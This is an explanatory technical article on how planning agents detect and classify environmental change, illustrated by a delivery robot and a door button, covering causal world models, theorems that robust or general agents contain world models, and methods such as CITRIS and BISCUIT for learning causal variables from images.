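# Detecting environmental change and deciding when an agent must revise its plans

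## Agents, plans, world models and kinds of change

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. A warehouse robot is an agent, and so is a program that books flights through a website. Any agent that plans several steps ahead relies on assumptions about how its surroundings behave, for instance that a certain button opens a certain door. Some of these assumptions eventually stop holding, and the agent then has to detect the change, find out what is different and decide whether its plan will still work. Work on this problem draws on reinforcement learning (training agents by reward), robot planning, the statistics of change detection, and causal inference, which studies what an action causes as opposed to what merely tends to accompany it.

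A small example can illustrate most of the ideas. A delivery robot takes parcels from a mailroom to an office. Its route goes through a closed door with a button beside it. The robot presses the button, the door opens, and the robot drives through.

### The agent and its environment

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning defines the environment as everything outside the agent, which includes anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. By that rule, the robot's motors and camera are part of the environment, as are the door and the ceiling lights, and a worn wheel counts as a change in the environment.

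Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, which for the robot might consist of its position and whether the door is open. The agent selects an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, a).

The transition rule gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. If the robot is at the button and the door is closed, for example, the action "press" might open the door with probability 0.99 and leave it closed with probability 0.01. The textbook treats this condition, the Markov property, as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the door locks itself after three presses in a minute, the state must include the number of recent presses.

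Agents rarely observe the state directly. A robot, for example, gets an observation o, such as a camera image, which has probability P(o | s) when the state is s. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The goal is expressed as a reward, a number the agent receives at every step and whose long-run total it tries to maximize.

### Plans, skills and world models

The robotics dissertation *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) sets out the classical account of a plan. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. For example, "press" requires the robot to be beside the button, and its effect is that the door is open. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions produce and the final state satisfies the goal. Validity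 is relative to the model of the actions, so if someone disconnects the button overnight, the robot's plan is still valid under its model but fails when the robot carries it out.

A skill is a reusable piece of behaviour that runs over many steps, such as "get through the door". The usual formal description has the states in which the skill can start, a policy that controls it and a rule for when it stops. Quartey points out that a skill may stop without succeeding, because time ran out or something went wrong. A skill therefore also needs an expected result for the agent to check the outcome against.

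A world model predicts the next state or observation from the current state and an action, so it is in effect the agent's estimate of the transition rule. How much it has to predict depends on its use. In Quartey's example of a door, a task planner may need to know only whether the door becomes open, a motion planner needs the resulting geometry, and a controller may need velocities and contact forces. What the model predicts also limits which changes the agent can detect. A model that records only "open" and "closed" cannot register that a door has begun to swing more slowly.

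### Five things that can happen in the corridor

| Event | Kind of change | What differs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dims the lights | Observation | P(o \| s): the same door gives a darker image |
| An electrician rewires the button to another door | Mechanism | P(s′ \| s, a): pressing no longer opens this door |
| The door sticks once | Passing disturbance | Nothing |
| The dispatcher sends a new delivery address | Goal | The reward: a different office now counts as success |
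| The button's contact wears out | Drift | P(s′ \| s, a), by a little more each week |

A mechanism is the rule that sets one variable from its direct causes, in this case the rule that links the button to the door. Rewiring and wear both alter this rule and differ only in how the change unfolds. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) describe every change along three axes: what changes, how it unfolds over time, and how directly the agent can observe it. In their scheme, the rewired button is "dynamics/abrupt/partial", because the robot learns of the change only through failed presses, while the new address is "reward/abrupt/explicit". How the agent should treat old records depends on the time course. It should discount them quickly after an abrupt change, give more weight to recent ones under gradual drift, and store them for the next time if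 the change recurs (say the door stands open every weekday morning).

The sticking door differs from the other examples because it need not involve any change in the environment. If the transition rule already gives each press a one per cent chance of failure, an occasional failure is consistent with that rule. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, reserve the word "novelty" for a permanent shift in observations or transitions, as opposed to one-off errors. A single failed press looks the same whether the door stuck, the contact wore down or an electrician made a change, so distinguishing these causes takes repeated evidence and a statistical test.

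Movement is not change either. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the case of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The scene differs from moment to moment, yet nothing has shifted until someone replaces the rule, for instance with random moves. They split a single step of interaction into five factors, any of which can change:

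p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The factors are the starting state, the observation, the agent's choice of action, the transition and the reward r. The action factor changes if, for example, an engineer moves the policy onto hardware with lower numerical precision.

Where an event falls in this list depends partly on what the modeller puts into the state. The table above leaves light out of the robot's state, so dimming the corridor counts as a change to the observation. Wibowo and colleagues include light in the state, assigning a fixed change of appearance to the starting state and moving light to the transition rule. They keep the observation factor for properties of the camera. Both conventions are defensible, but a claim that a method "handles observation changes" is hard to interpret without knowing which one its author used.

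### Four questions

An agent in the middle of a task must answer four questions. Has something changed? What changed? Does it matter for this plan? What should the agent revise? Answering one question often doesn't answer the others, so an alarm should not automatically trigger a new plan.

If the button the electrician rewired serves a door on the other side of the building, the change is real and lasting, but the delivery plan is as sound as before. Dimmed lights in the right corridor also leave the route intact, though the software that recognises an open door may need adjusting. By contrast, the new address makes the plan useless even though every door and button works as it did yesterday.

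Changes for the better are easy to miss because nothing fails. *NovGrid* (2022), a grid-world test environment, includes a door that at first needs a key and later becomes unlocked. An agent that no longer explores may keep fetching the key forever. It still reaches its goal every time, but misses the extra reward from the shorter route. Regret is the standard term for this loss, measured against the best policy for the current environment.

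A change can also leave no trace in what the agent observes. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. Then the probabilities swap and the camera image becomes mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70 per cent of the time, so it cannot detect the change from these observations alone. The difference can show only when the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a less contrived case, in which a door that used to open with a yellow key now opens only with a blue one, and the agent has to encounter the difference to become aware of it. When a detector reports no change, this is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, at least for parts of the environment the agent has not interacted with lately.

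A prediction can also fail when nothing has changed, because the model was wrong from the start. For example, an agent that has never pressed the button in wet weather may discover an error that was always in its model when it first does so.

Run and Ding's criterion for old evidence also helps decide whether a change matters. They count a stored record as valid, whatever its age, if using it makes present decisions no worse than ignoring it would. By the same reasoning, a change matters to a plan if it alters which action is best or how likely the plan is to succeed, so even a large change may not matter.

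### Structural causal models

The transition rule as written so far, P(s′ | s, a), covers the robot, the button and the door in a single block. This is a weakness when the agent needs to work out what changed, because wrong predictions do not reveal which part of the rule is faulty.

A structural causal model breaks the block up. In the form that Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, review, each variable gets its own equation,

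xᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, εᵢ),

where Paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents"), εᵢ for noise from outside the system, and the function fᵢ is the mechanism. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph. For the corridor a reasonable graph is

press → current → door → image ← light.

If the noise terms are independent of one another and the arrows form no loops, the probability of the whole system is the product of the separate terms P(xᵢ | Paᵢ). An intervention replaces one of those terms and leaves the others unchanged. In Lange and Kording's example, turning on a hose wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets it. The electrician's visit likewise replaces the mechanism linking press to current, while the robot's model of hinges and camera images remains correct. Hopes for causal world models rest largely on this property, called modularity, because if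 changes in the environment are local, repairs to the model can be local too.

Buttons and doors fit a fixed causal graph with independent noise terms unusually well, but it is unclear how often real environments do. Lange and Kording call the independence of the noise terms "a convenient fiction", and they describe simple physical scenes that are hard to represent with a fixed graph. In a ring of dominoes, which domino topples which depends on where somebody gives the first push, so the direction of the arrows depends on the intervention itself.

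### Seeing a press and making one

Causal models distinguish between observing that a variable has some value, X = x, and setting it to that value, written do(X = x). The two can give quite different predictions.

Suppose the wire behind the button has been dead for months. A guard at a desk opens the door whenever on duty, which is half the time. The robot's training records come from a period when human operators steered it, and the operators could see the desk. They pressed the button on 90 per cent of passes with the guard present and on 10 per cent of passes without. In those records the door opens after most presses:

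P(open | press) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Without a press the figure is 0.1, so the button looks decisive. Now the robot travels alone and presses on every pass, guard or no guard. Its presses no longer carry any information about the desk, and

P(open | do(press)) = P(guard on duty) = 0.5.

The probability is also 0.5 if the robot never presses.

Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study the same problem in agents built on language models that coordinate separate services. Such an agent may learn accurately from past records that a shipment follows a payment update, and still predict the wrong result when it changes the payment itself. This happens when a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, as the guard does. They prove that, once the agent intervenes, the predictor that best fits the observational records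 has a mean squared error at least as large as the average squared distance between its prediction and the true mean under intervention. In the corridor that distance is 0.4, so the error is at least 0.16, and more records of the same kind will not lower this bound.

The operators' logs could include whether the guard was on duty, or the robot could press at random for a while and record what happens.

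### What makes a world model causal

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give the most explicit definition in the recent literature. They complain that "world model" has come to cover simulators, video predictors and compressed representations alike, and they define a causal world model by its parts. Write x for an observation such as an image, and r for a structured state that lists the entities in the scene, their attributes and the relations between them. Their own example is a robot at a table with a red and a blue block, where r holds each block's position and colour and also the fact that one leans on the other. In the corridor, r would hold the state of the door and whether the button is within the robot's reach. The parts are:

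- an inference model P(r | x), which turns the image into entities and relations;
- a transition model P(r′ | r, a), which predicts the next structured state;
- an action model P(a | r), which describes how actions depend on the state;
- a prediction model P(x′ | r′), which turns the predicted state back into an observation;
- a utility function, which scores actions and states against the goal.

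Chaining inference, transition and prediction gives the forecast of the next image:

P(x′ | x, a) = ∫∫ P(x′ | r′) P(r′ | r, a) P(r | x) dr dr′.

The same could be said of any competent video predictor. The causal content lies in a graph over the variables in r and in a condition on the transition model. Kori and Russo let P(r′ | r, a) stand for P(r′ | r, do(a)) only if the actions in the data were random, or if no unmeasured factor influenced both action and outcome once r is known. Every action must also have had some chance of occurring in each relevant state. If these conditions fail, the model is only predictive. A network's architecture therefore does not determine whether its predictions are causal. The same network would meet the conditions if it were trained on random presses, but not if it were trained on the operators' logs.

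*Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) defines a causal world model more briefly, as a learned approximation of the environment's structural causal model, with each action treated as an intervention that removes the influence of the action's usual causes. The survey *World Models* (2026) emphasizes the state representation, noting that a compressed state may contain everything needed for forecasting and still be useless for causal questions, because changing one part of it disturbs the others. The definitions also differ on goals. Kori and Russo include utility in the world model, so a new delivery address changes the model. A definition limited to the structural causal model excludes the address, which makes it easier to distinguish a changed goal from a changed mechanism.

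Kori and Russo's definition specifies the parts but gives no method for learning them, and extracting the variables in r from raw images is itself a hard problem. The definition also assumes that every relevant common cause either appears in the observations or can be inferred from them. A guard who sits out of the camera's view and leaves no other trace in the image violates that assumption.

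## Whether coping with change requires a causal model

The conditions for a causal world model are demanding, so a designer might hope to do without one. Neural networks adapt to a wide range of tasks without a built-in causal graph. They may rely on other regularities, or they may have learned something equivalent to a causal model.

An agent that has an accurate causal model and knows which mechanism changed can put the new mechanism into the model and compute the best policy for the altered environment. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that if every probability in the model is within ε of the truth, the regret grows only linearly in ε. The paper's main result is that, conversely, an agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model, however its designers built or trained it.

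### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

The setting is a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two extra nodes. At the decision node the agent chooses an option, and the utility node scores the result. The remaining nodes describe the environment. Take a variant of the corridor in which the robot must pick a route before it can see the door. The short route scores 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed, while a detour always scores 0.4. A guard, when on duty, usually opens the door:

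guard → door → utility ← route.

The agent has to handle local interventions, which replace a variable's value v by f(v) regardless of the other variables, such as locking a door or moving an object by a fixed distance. It also has to handle mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Finally, it must cope with losing some of its own inputs, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes explicit by adding "maskings included" to its restatement of the theorem. A local intervention can be defined without knowing the graph, so the argument is not circular.

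Suppose that for every such change the agent has a policy with regret at most δ. For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions below, these policies together determine an approximate graph and approximate probabilities for the variables upstream of the utility. Each recovered probability P′ satisfies

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the variable's parents, γ(0) = 0, and γ grows linearly while δ is small. Optimal policies therefore determine the causal model exactly. If the agent has some regret, weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph.

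The assumptions are substantial:

- The agent's choice does not affect any environment variable that bears on the utility. Picking a route or labelling an image qualifies, but pressing the button does not.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment variables. Otherwise an agent could ignore its surroundings altogether.
- The variables include every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.
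- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the list of variables and the utility function.
- The agent knows which change has occurred and cannot retrain afterwards. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a particular treatment, and who must make good decisions there without experimenting.

"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, which have probability zero when parameters are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. For example, if a variable affects only the spread of an outcome and the utility depends only on the outcome's average, changing that variable never alters the best decision, so its effect cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

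### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof relies on the points at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose the door is open on 80 per cent of passes when the guard is on duty and on 10 per cent otherwise. An investigator knows the scores but not these percentages, and can only tell the robot about changes and note which route it picks.

Let p be the unknown probability that the door is open when the guard is on duty. If the investigator announces that the guard is on duty, the robot takes the short route. If the announcement is that somebody has locked the door, it takes the detour. The investigator then describes a mixture, with the guard on duty with probability q and the door locked with probability 1 − q. The short route is now worth qp on average and the detour 0.4, so an optimal robot switches at

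q_crit · p = 0.4, which gives p = 0.4 / q_crit.

The robot switches at q = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

When the guard is away, the robot already prefers the detour, so the investigator mixes "guard away" (probability q) with "door wedged open" (probability 1 − q). The short route is worth qp₀ + (1 − q), where p₀ is the probability that the door is open without the guard. The robot switches routes at q = 2/3, which gives p₀ = 1 − 0.6/q = 0.1. Since p and p₀ differ, the guard's presence must be a cause of the door's state.

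The procedure then moves one step upstream. With the guard's schedule left alone, a mixture with the locked door produces a switch at q = 8/9, so the door is open on 45 per cent of ordinary passes. Solving 0.8g + 0.1(1 − g) = 0.45 gives g = 0.5, the fraction of the time the guard is on duty. This is recovered from the robot's routes alone, even though the robot may never have seen the guard. The general proof repeats this step along every path that leads to the utility, using the probabilities already recovered and holding the variables off the path fixed. To find a variable's parents, the investigator varies the fixed variables one at a time and checks whether the recovered probability changes.

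A robot with regret of up to 0.02 may switch anywhere between q = 0.475 and q = 0.525, so the estimate of p can fall anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84. If the guard's presence changed the door's chances by only a percentage point or two, the investigator could not distinguish that effect from error.

### Actions that change the environment

The theorem excludes tasks in which the agent acts to change something, as most robots do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means that the action affects the utility through the environment, as when a sprinkler controller earns its reward by making the grass wet.

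Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), sets out the algorithm and what it requires. In its worked example, a variable B influences a variable A, and the agent scores 1 if its decision matches A. With B set to 0, the agent's choice switches at q = 5/7, and the formula returns the correct value, P(A = 0 | B = 0) = 0.7. The agent's decision also influences B, but the algorithm does not recover that influence. The user has to specify which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. Applied to press → current → door, the algorithm would need the link from press to current in advance and would recover the link from current to door. An electrician who rewires the button changes the link from press to current, which the user has to supply.

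The requirement is weaker for sequential tasks, where an action's effects arrive at the next time step. The algorithm treats the previous action as another environment variable and learns its delayed effects like any others, so only effects within the same step must be known beforehand. The workshop version needs an optimal agent and assumes that transition probabilities stay constant over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm's irrigation system, where a model recovered from two successive days in the rainy season has no link between irrigation and soil moisture because the soil is wet anyway. That model will be wrong when the dry season comes. They suggest adding time to the state, but the agent must then respond optimally to interventions on time.

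### Many goals in an unchanging environment

An agent can also be general in that it pursues many different goals in an unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents which succeed at sufficiently varied multi-step goals must learn a model of their environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

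They consider an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, which the agent observes in full. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a), with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

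The method again relies on forced choices. One could have the robot commit, with its first move, to getting the door to open either on more than k of a series of presses or on at most k. The robot meets its goal if it achieves the option it chose. The value of k at which it switches options indicates how often the button works.

For a button that works 99 per cent of the time, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.015. The same bound applies to the 1 per cent chance that the door sticks, so the error could be larger than the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore know nothing about rare failures. Richens and colleagues also show that even an optimal policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if the agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

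This theorem requires less causal knowledge because it recovers the transition rule as a single block. Suppose a lamp beside the button lights up whenever the door opens. The rule is that both events follow a press, whether the door motor powers the lamp or the lamp circuit triggers the motor. In an unchanging building, the agent doesn't need to know which, whatever its goal. Once the lamp burns out, the two causal graphs give different forecasts, so an agent that must cope with such changes has to tell them apart. Richens and Everitt show that the optimal policies under all changes to the environment also determine the optimal policies under all changes of goal, so coping with altered mechanisms requires at least as much knowledge as coping with new goals.

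*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and to environments they see only in part. It also notes an exception. If every state looks the same, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, and then nobody can recover them from the policy. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also handle partial observation. They recover a model of the observations by restarting the environment and recreating the same history many times.

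### The cost of a hidden common cause

A model can also predict recorded data perfectly and still be wrong about the agent's own actions, as the operators' logs with the unseen guard showed. Song and Cai calculate the size of this error for a linear-Gaussian system, in which effects are weighted sums and the noise is normally distributed. A hidden variable influences module j of the system through weights Vⱼ with strength γ. When the agent sets an action itself, the expected value of the hidden variable differs by μ_shift from what the same action would imply in the logs. The best observational predictor then has a squared error under intervention of at least

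γ² ‖Vⱼ μ_shift‖².

The gap is zero if γ = 0, which means the hidden variable has no effect on the outcome, or if Vⱼ μ_shift = 0. The second condition holds when the training actions were random, when the observed state reveals the hidden variable, or when the shift is in a direction that does not affect module j. The corridor is not Gaussian, but the same arithmetic applies. The shift there has size 0.4, and its square is the earlier bound of 0.16.

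The error also spreads downstream, and Song and Cai calculate its size there by multiplying the weights along each causal path and adding the products. If two paths to a module have products of 0.5 and 0.5, the full error reaches it, but if the products are 0.5 and −0.5, the error cancels out. A biased model can therefore forecast some variables correctly.

A learned causal model may still not do better, because errors in its mechanisms travel along the same paths. If each mechanism has a mean squared error of at most ε, the causal model is guaranteed to do better only when the observational gap exceeds ε times the square of the summed path strengths. With a gap of 0.16 and two contributing mechanisms of strength 1, ε must be below 0.04. If effects feed back on themselves strongly enough, even small errors grow without limit.

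Song and Cai also bound the number of trials needed to find the arrows. Suppose there are ten true arrows, each trial has a 0.5 chance of carrying out the relevant intervention, and the agent has a 0.5 chance of detecting the response. Then 22 trials per arrow are enough to find all ten with probability 0.95. The bound covers only missed arrows. A coincidence could still add a false one, because their rule keeps an arrow after a single apparent success.

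### Objections and replies

The robot in the route example cannot see the guard or the door, but it responds correctly to every change because somebody describes the change to it. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a commentary on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents have to learn of changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt anticipated this objection, arguing that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one and so requires at least the same knowledge.

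The reply is logically sound, but the theorem's premise of low regret becomes much harder to meet. From the mailroom, a locked door and a wedged-open door look the same. A robot without a description of the change must treat them alike, and its best policy is to take the short route with probability 0.6, which leaves a regret of 0.24 in both cases. Because this regret is not low, the theorem reveals little about such a robot. How an agent gets from observations to a correct description of the change is a separate problem.

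*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) does not assume that the agent is told when a change occurs. Its agent maintains a joint probability distribution over the current state and the change that may have occurred, and updates it with each observation. The planning problem keeps the mathematical form that standard solvers for partly observed environments use. Because the framework starts from a causal model, it provides further evidence that such models are useful, but does not show that agents need them.

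The same commentary calls the term "world model" misleading. The theorem shows that an outsider can compute a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but the agent need not consult one internally. Economists can likewise compute a utility function from a person's consistent bets without supposing that the person has it in their head. Richens and Everitt formally claim only that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. A sufficiently detailed lookup table from announced changes to routes would satisfy that claim. The companion result on goals appears in its conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, and the later change from "need" to "contain" in the title fits what the proof shows. Neither theorem implies that a designer should build an explicit causal graph into an agent.

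A second commentary, *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, identifies three further assumptions in the version of the theorem that allows some regret. The agent must still choose deterministically, its regret must be small in every situation and not just on average, and its switching points must be the optimal ones, slightly shifted. With two routes, irregular switching would matter little, because every switch would still fall between 0.475 and 0.525. With many options, it is less clear that the bound holds. The exact theorem for optimal agents does not depend on these assumptions.

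In practice, the range of changes is probably the greater limitation. The theorem assumes low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, which no deployed agent achieves. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have learned correspondingly less. For example, a robot that only has to cope with dimmed lights doesn't need to know the guard's roster.

The theorem also does not imply that training will produce a causal model. It gives a reason to expect training to favour one, but the data may not contain the necessary information. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that learns from pairs of features and labels. Without further assumptions, no training method can determine from such pairs alone whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels, and the classifier needs that information to perform well under shifts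 in either.

An agent that may relearn after a change can start with a poor model and repair it, so the issue is then how quickly it adapts. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of two variables, one of which causes the other, and finds that the model with the correct causal direction adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause.

Evidence so far is mixed on whether it helps to build an explicit causal graph into a model. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without an explicit graph on matched training data. The graph makes no difference to errors in unfamiliar conditions when the models observe the whole environment, but the correct graph keeps errors from spreading when they observe only part of it or when its layout changes.

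## Learning causal variables from raw observations

So far, the corridor robot's causal graph has used variables given in advance (door, light and guard), but its camera records only pixels. Causal representation learning tries to recover the causal variables, and often the graph linking them, from such raw data.

The usual set-up has two layers. Hidden variables z = (z₁, …, z_d) follow a structural causal model, and an unknown mixing function g turns them into the observation:

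x = g(z).

In the corridor, z might hold the door's angle and the brightness of the lights, while g describes how the scene becomes pixel values, including the effects of shadows and the camera's optics. Most results assume that g never maps two different states to the same image. This excludes variables that don't affect the image, such as the current behind the button, so a method that works from pixels has to treat press → current → door as a single link from press to door.

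No method can recover z exactly, because nothing in the images determines which variable comes first or whether the door's angle is in degrees or radians. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, set out two attainable standards. Under component-wise identifiability, each learned variable is a function of exactly one true variable,

ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)),

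where π relabels the variables and ψⱼ is invertible. Rescaling is the simplest such function, but ψⱼ may also stretch some parts of the scale more than others. Block-level identifiability is weaker. The method separates groups of variables from one another, but the coordinates within a group may stay mixed.

### The rotation example

Suppose the door's angle z₁ and the light level z₂ vary independently, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 in suitable units. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

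u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new variables also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly normal variables means that they are independent. A different mixing function,

g′(u, v) = g((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2),

turns them into exactly the same images with exactly the same probabilities. More images will not help, and any other angle of rotation would work as well. The difficulty is not peculiar to normal distributions. As Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, put it, learning causal variables together with a causal model from pixels is impossible from observational data alone.

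The rotated variables u and v are not modular, so repairs do not stay local. Fitting a stronger spring to the door changes only the mechanism of z₁, but both u and v then behave differently.

Mixed features also harm networks that learn from labels. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) built a toy dataset in which a binary variable B normally copies its cause A, and B is easier to infer from the data than A. Of 40,000 training samples, 400 came from interventions that set B at random. The trained network predicted A with 99.97 per cent accuracy on ordinary data but only 58.56 per cent when B was random, because its feature for A also contained information about B. Giving the interventional samples equal weight in training raised accuracy to 68.65 per cent when B was random, but lowered it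 to 93.24 per cent on ordinary data. They then added a penalty that pushes the features for A and B towards statistical independence on the interventional samples. This made predictions more robust on face images and in toxic-comment detection. However, the method cannot discover causal relations, so the designer must already know that A causes B.

### What breaks the tie

The rotated axes fit because nothing in the data distinguishes the door from the light. Researchers have found several kinds of extra information for telling them apart.

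The most studied approach uses interventions on single variables. Suppose the robot has one batch of images from ordinary days and another from days when a technician had turned up the lights by one unit. The mean of z₂ shifts by 1 and the mean of z₁ stays the same. In the rotated description, the means of u and v both shift by 0.71, so a single change in the building appears as two. If a method can assume that only one mechanism changes per batch, it can therefore reject the rotated axes. When the mixing function is linear and the interventions cut each variable off from its causes, this approach recovers the graph and the variables up to relabelling and rescaling. Nonlinear versions need stronger conditions and allow each ψⱼ to be a nonlinear rescaling. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, note that single-variable interventions have to cover essentially every variable,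 so a scene with a hundred variables needs about a hundred batches.

Brehmer and colleagues learn causal variables from pairs of observations, one from before and one from after a random intervention, with no record of what changed. Everything except the altered variable and its effects stays the same, including the noise, so comparing the two observations isolates the change. The method recovers the variables up to relabelling and an invertible function of each. Real robots seldom get such clean pairs, because people walk past and clouds move between frames.

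*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) learns from ordinary video, which is easier to collect. It requires a record of which variables an intervention targeted at each step, but not the values it gave them. It also assumes that the causal process stays the same over time and that causes take at least one step to act. In general, it cannot distinguish two variables that interventions always target together or never target, for the same reason as in the rotation example.

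Even then, recovery may be partial. In an example from the paper, a ball moves freely inside one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the other box without changing its relative position within the box. CITRIS can therefore assign only the choice of box to the intervened variable, and it groups the relative position with everything else that no intervention affected. Lippe and colleagues call the recoverable part the "minimal causal variable". It may have several dimensions, in which case the guarantee applies to them as a group. This loss is tolerable for an agent because the recovered part is what its actions can influence.

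Sparsity is another way to choose between descriptions. If pressing the button moves only the door and flipping the switch moves only the light, the true description needs two arrows from actions to variables, whereas the rotated one needs four. Li and colleagues describe a family of methods that penalise the total strength of the estimated arrows, which favours the description with two. If the graph is sparse in the right places, these methods can recover each variable up to relabelling and an invertible function. However, the penalty would select the wrong axes if one action raised the door's angle and the light level equally, while another raised the angle and lowered the light by the same amount. The rotated description would then need two arrows and the true one four.

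### From video to variables, step by step

An agent usually knows what it did but not which variables its action affected. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, address this case.

Each training example consists of a frame xᵗ⁻¹, an action Rᵗ and the next frame xᵗ, without labels for the causal variables. The action can be anything the agent can log, such as a button code or the coordinates of a robot arm.

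The central assumption is that each variable has two mechanisms, its usual course and an altered one, and that a hidden on/off variable Iᵢ selects between them. This variable depends on the action and the previous state, so a press can count only if the robot is within reach of the button. Given the previous state and these on/off variables, the causal variables are independent of one another:

p(zᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹, Rᵗ) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹, Iᵢᵗ).

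BISCUIT is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one (the encoder) compresses an image into a few numbers and the other (the decoder) redraws the image from them. Further small networks estimate each Iᵢ from the action and the previous frame's numbers, and forecast each zᵢ from those numbers and its own Iᵢ. Training minimizes, on average over the data,

−log p(xᵗ | zᵗ) + KL( q(zᵗ | xᵗ) ‖ ∏ᵢ p(zᵢᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹, Iᵢᵗ) ).

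The left-hand term is large when the decoder reconstructs the frame poorly, so the numbers must retain what the image shows. In the other term, q is the distribution the encoder produces from the new frame, and KL measures how much q differs from the forecast (zero when the two are identical).

The forecast term is what singles out the right axes. Suppose a press shifts the door's expected angle by 1 and the switch shifts the expected light level by 1. The expected values are then:

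| Action | z₁ (door) | z₂ (light) | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The door and the light each take two values, so an on/off variable can represent either one. The rotated variables u and v each take three values, so a forecast of either from an on/off variable must treat two cases as the same, which raises the loss.

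For this to work in general, each variable needs a different interaction pattern, meaning the list of actions that switch it on. Opposite patterns count as the same, because either one determines the other, and no variable can be always on or always off. With m different actions there are 2ᵐ on/off patterns. Excluding the two constant patterns and counting each pair of opposites once leaves 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1, so K variables need at least ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions. Five actions are enough for 15 variables and eight for 127. This count holds only if an action's targets don't depend on the state. In the worst case, every state needs its own set of actions.

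With more than two variables, Lippe and colleagues also require an interaction's effect on a variable's distribution to vary, as it does when the shift depends on the previous state. If the effect is always the same, such as adding a fixed amount under normally distributed noise, the variables may again be unidentifiable.

Under these conditions, BISCUIT recovers every variable up to relabelling and an invertible function of each. Standard independence tests then identify the graph, because all arrows run forward in time. Someone must still work out which recovered variable represents the door, perhaps by pressing the button and checking which Iᵢ turns on.

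On three simulated datasets inspired by robotics, BISCUIT identified the causal variables more accurately than earlier methods. In one of them, a kitchen with objects such as a microwave and a stove, it could also render states it had not seen in training. Both BISCUIT and CITRIS can start from a pretrained autoencoder. A normalizing flow, which is an invertible neural network, then separates the variables that are mixed together in the autoencoder's encoding.

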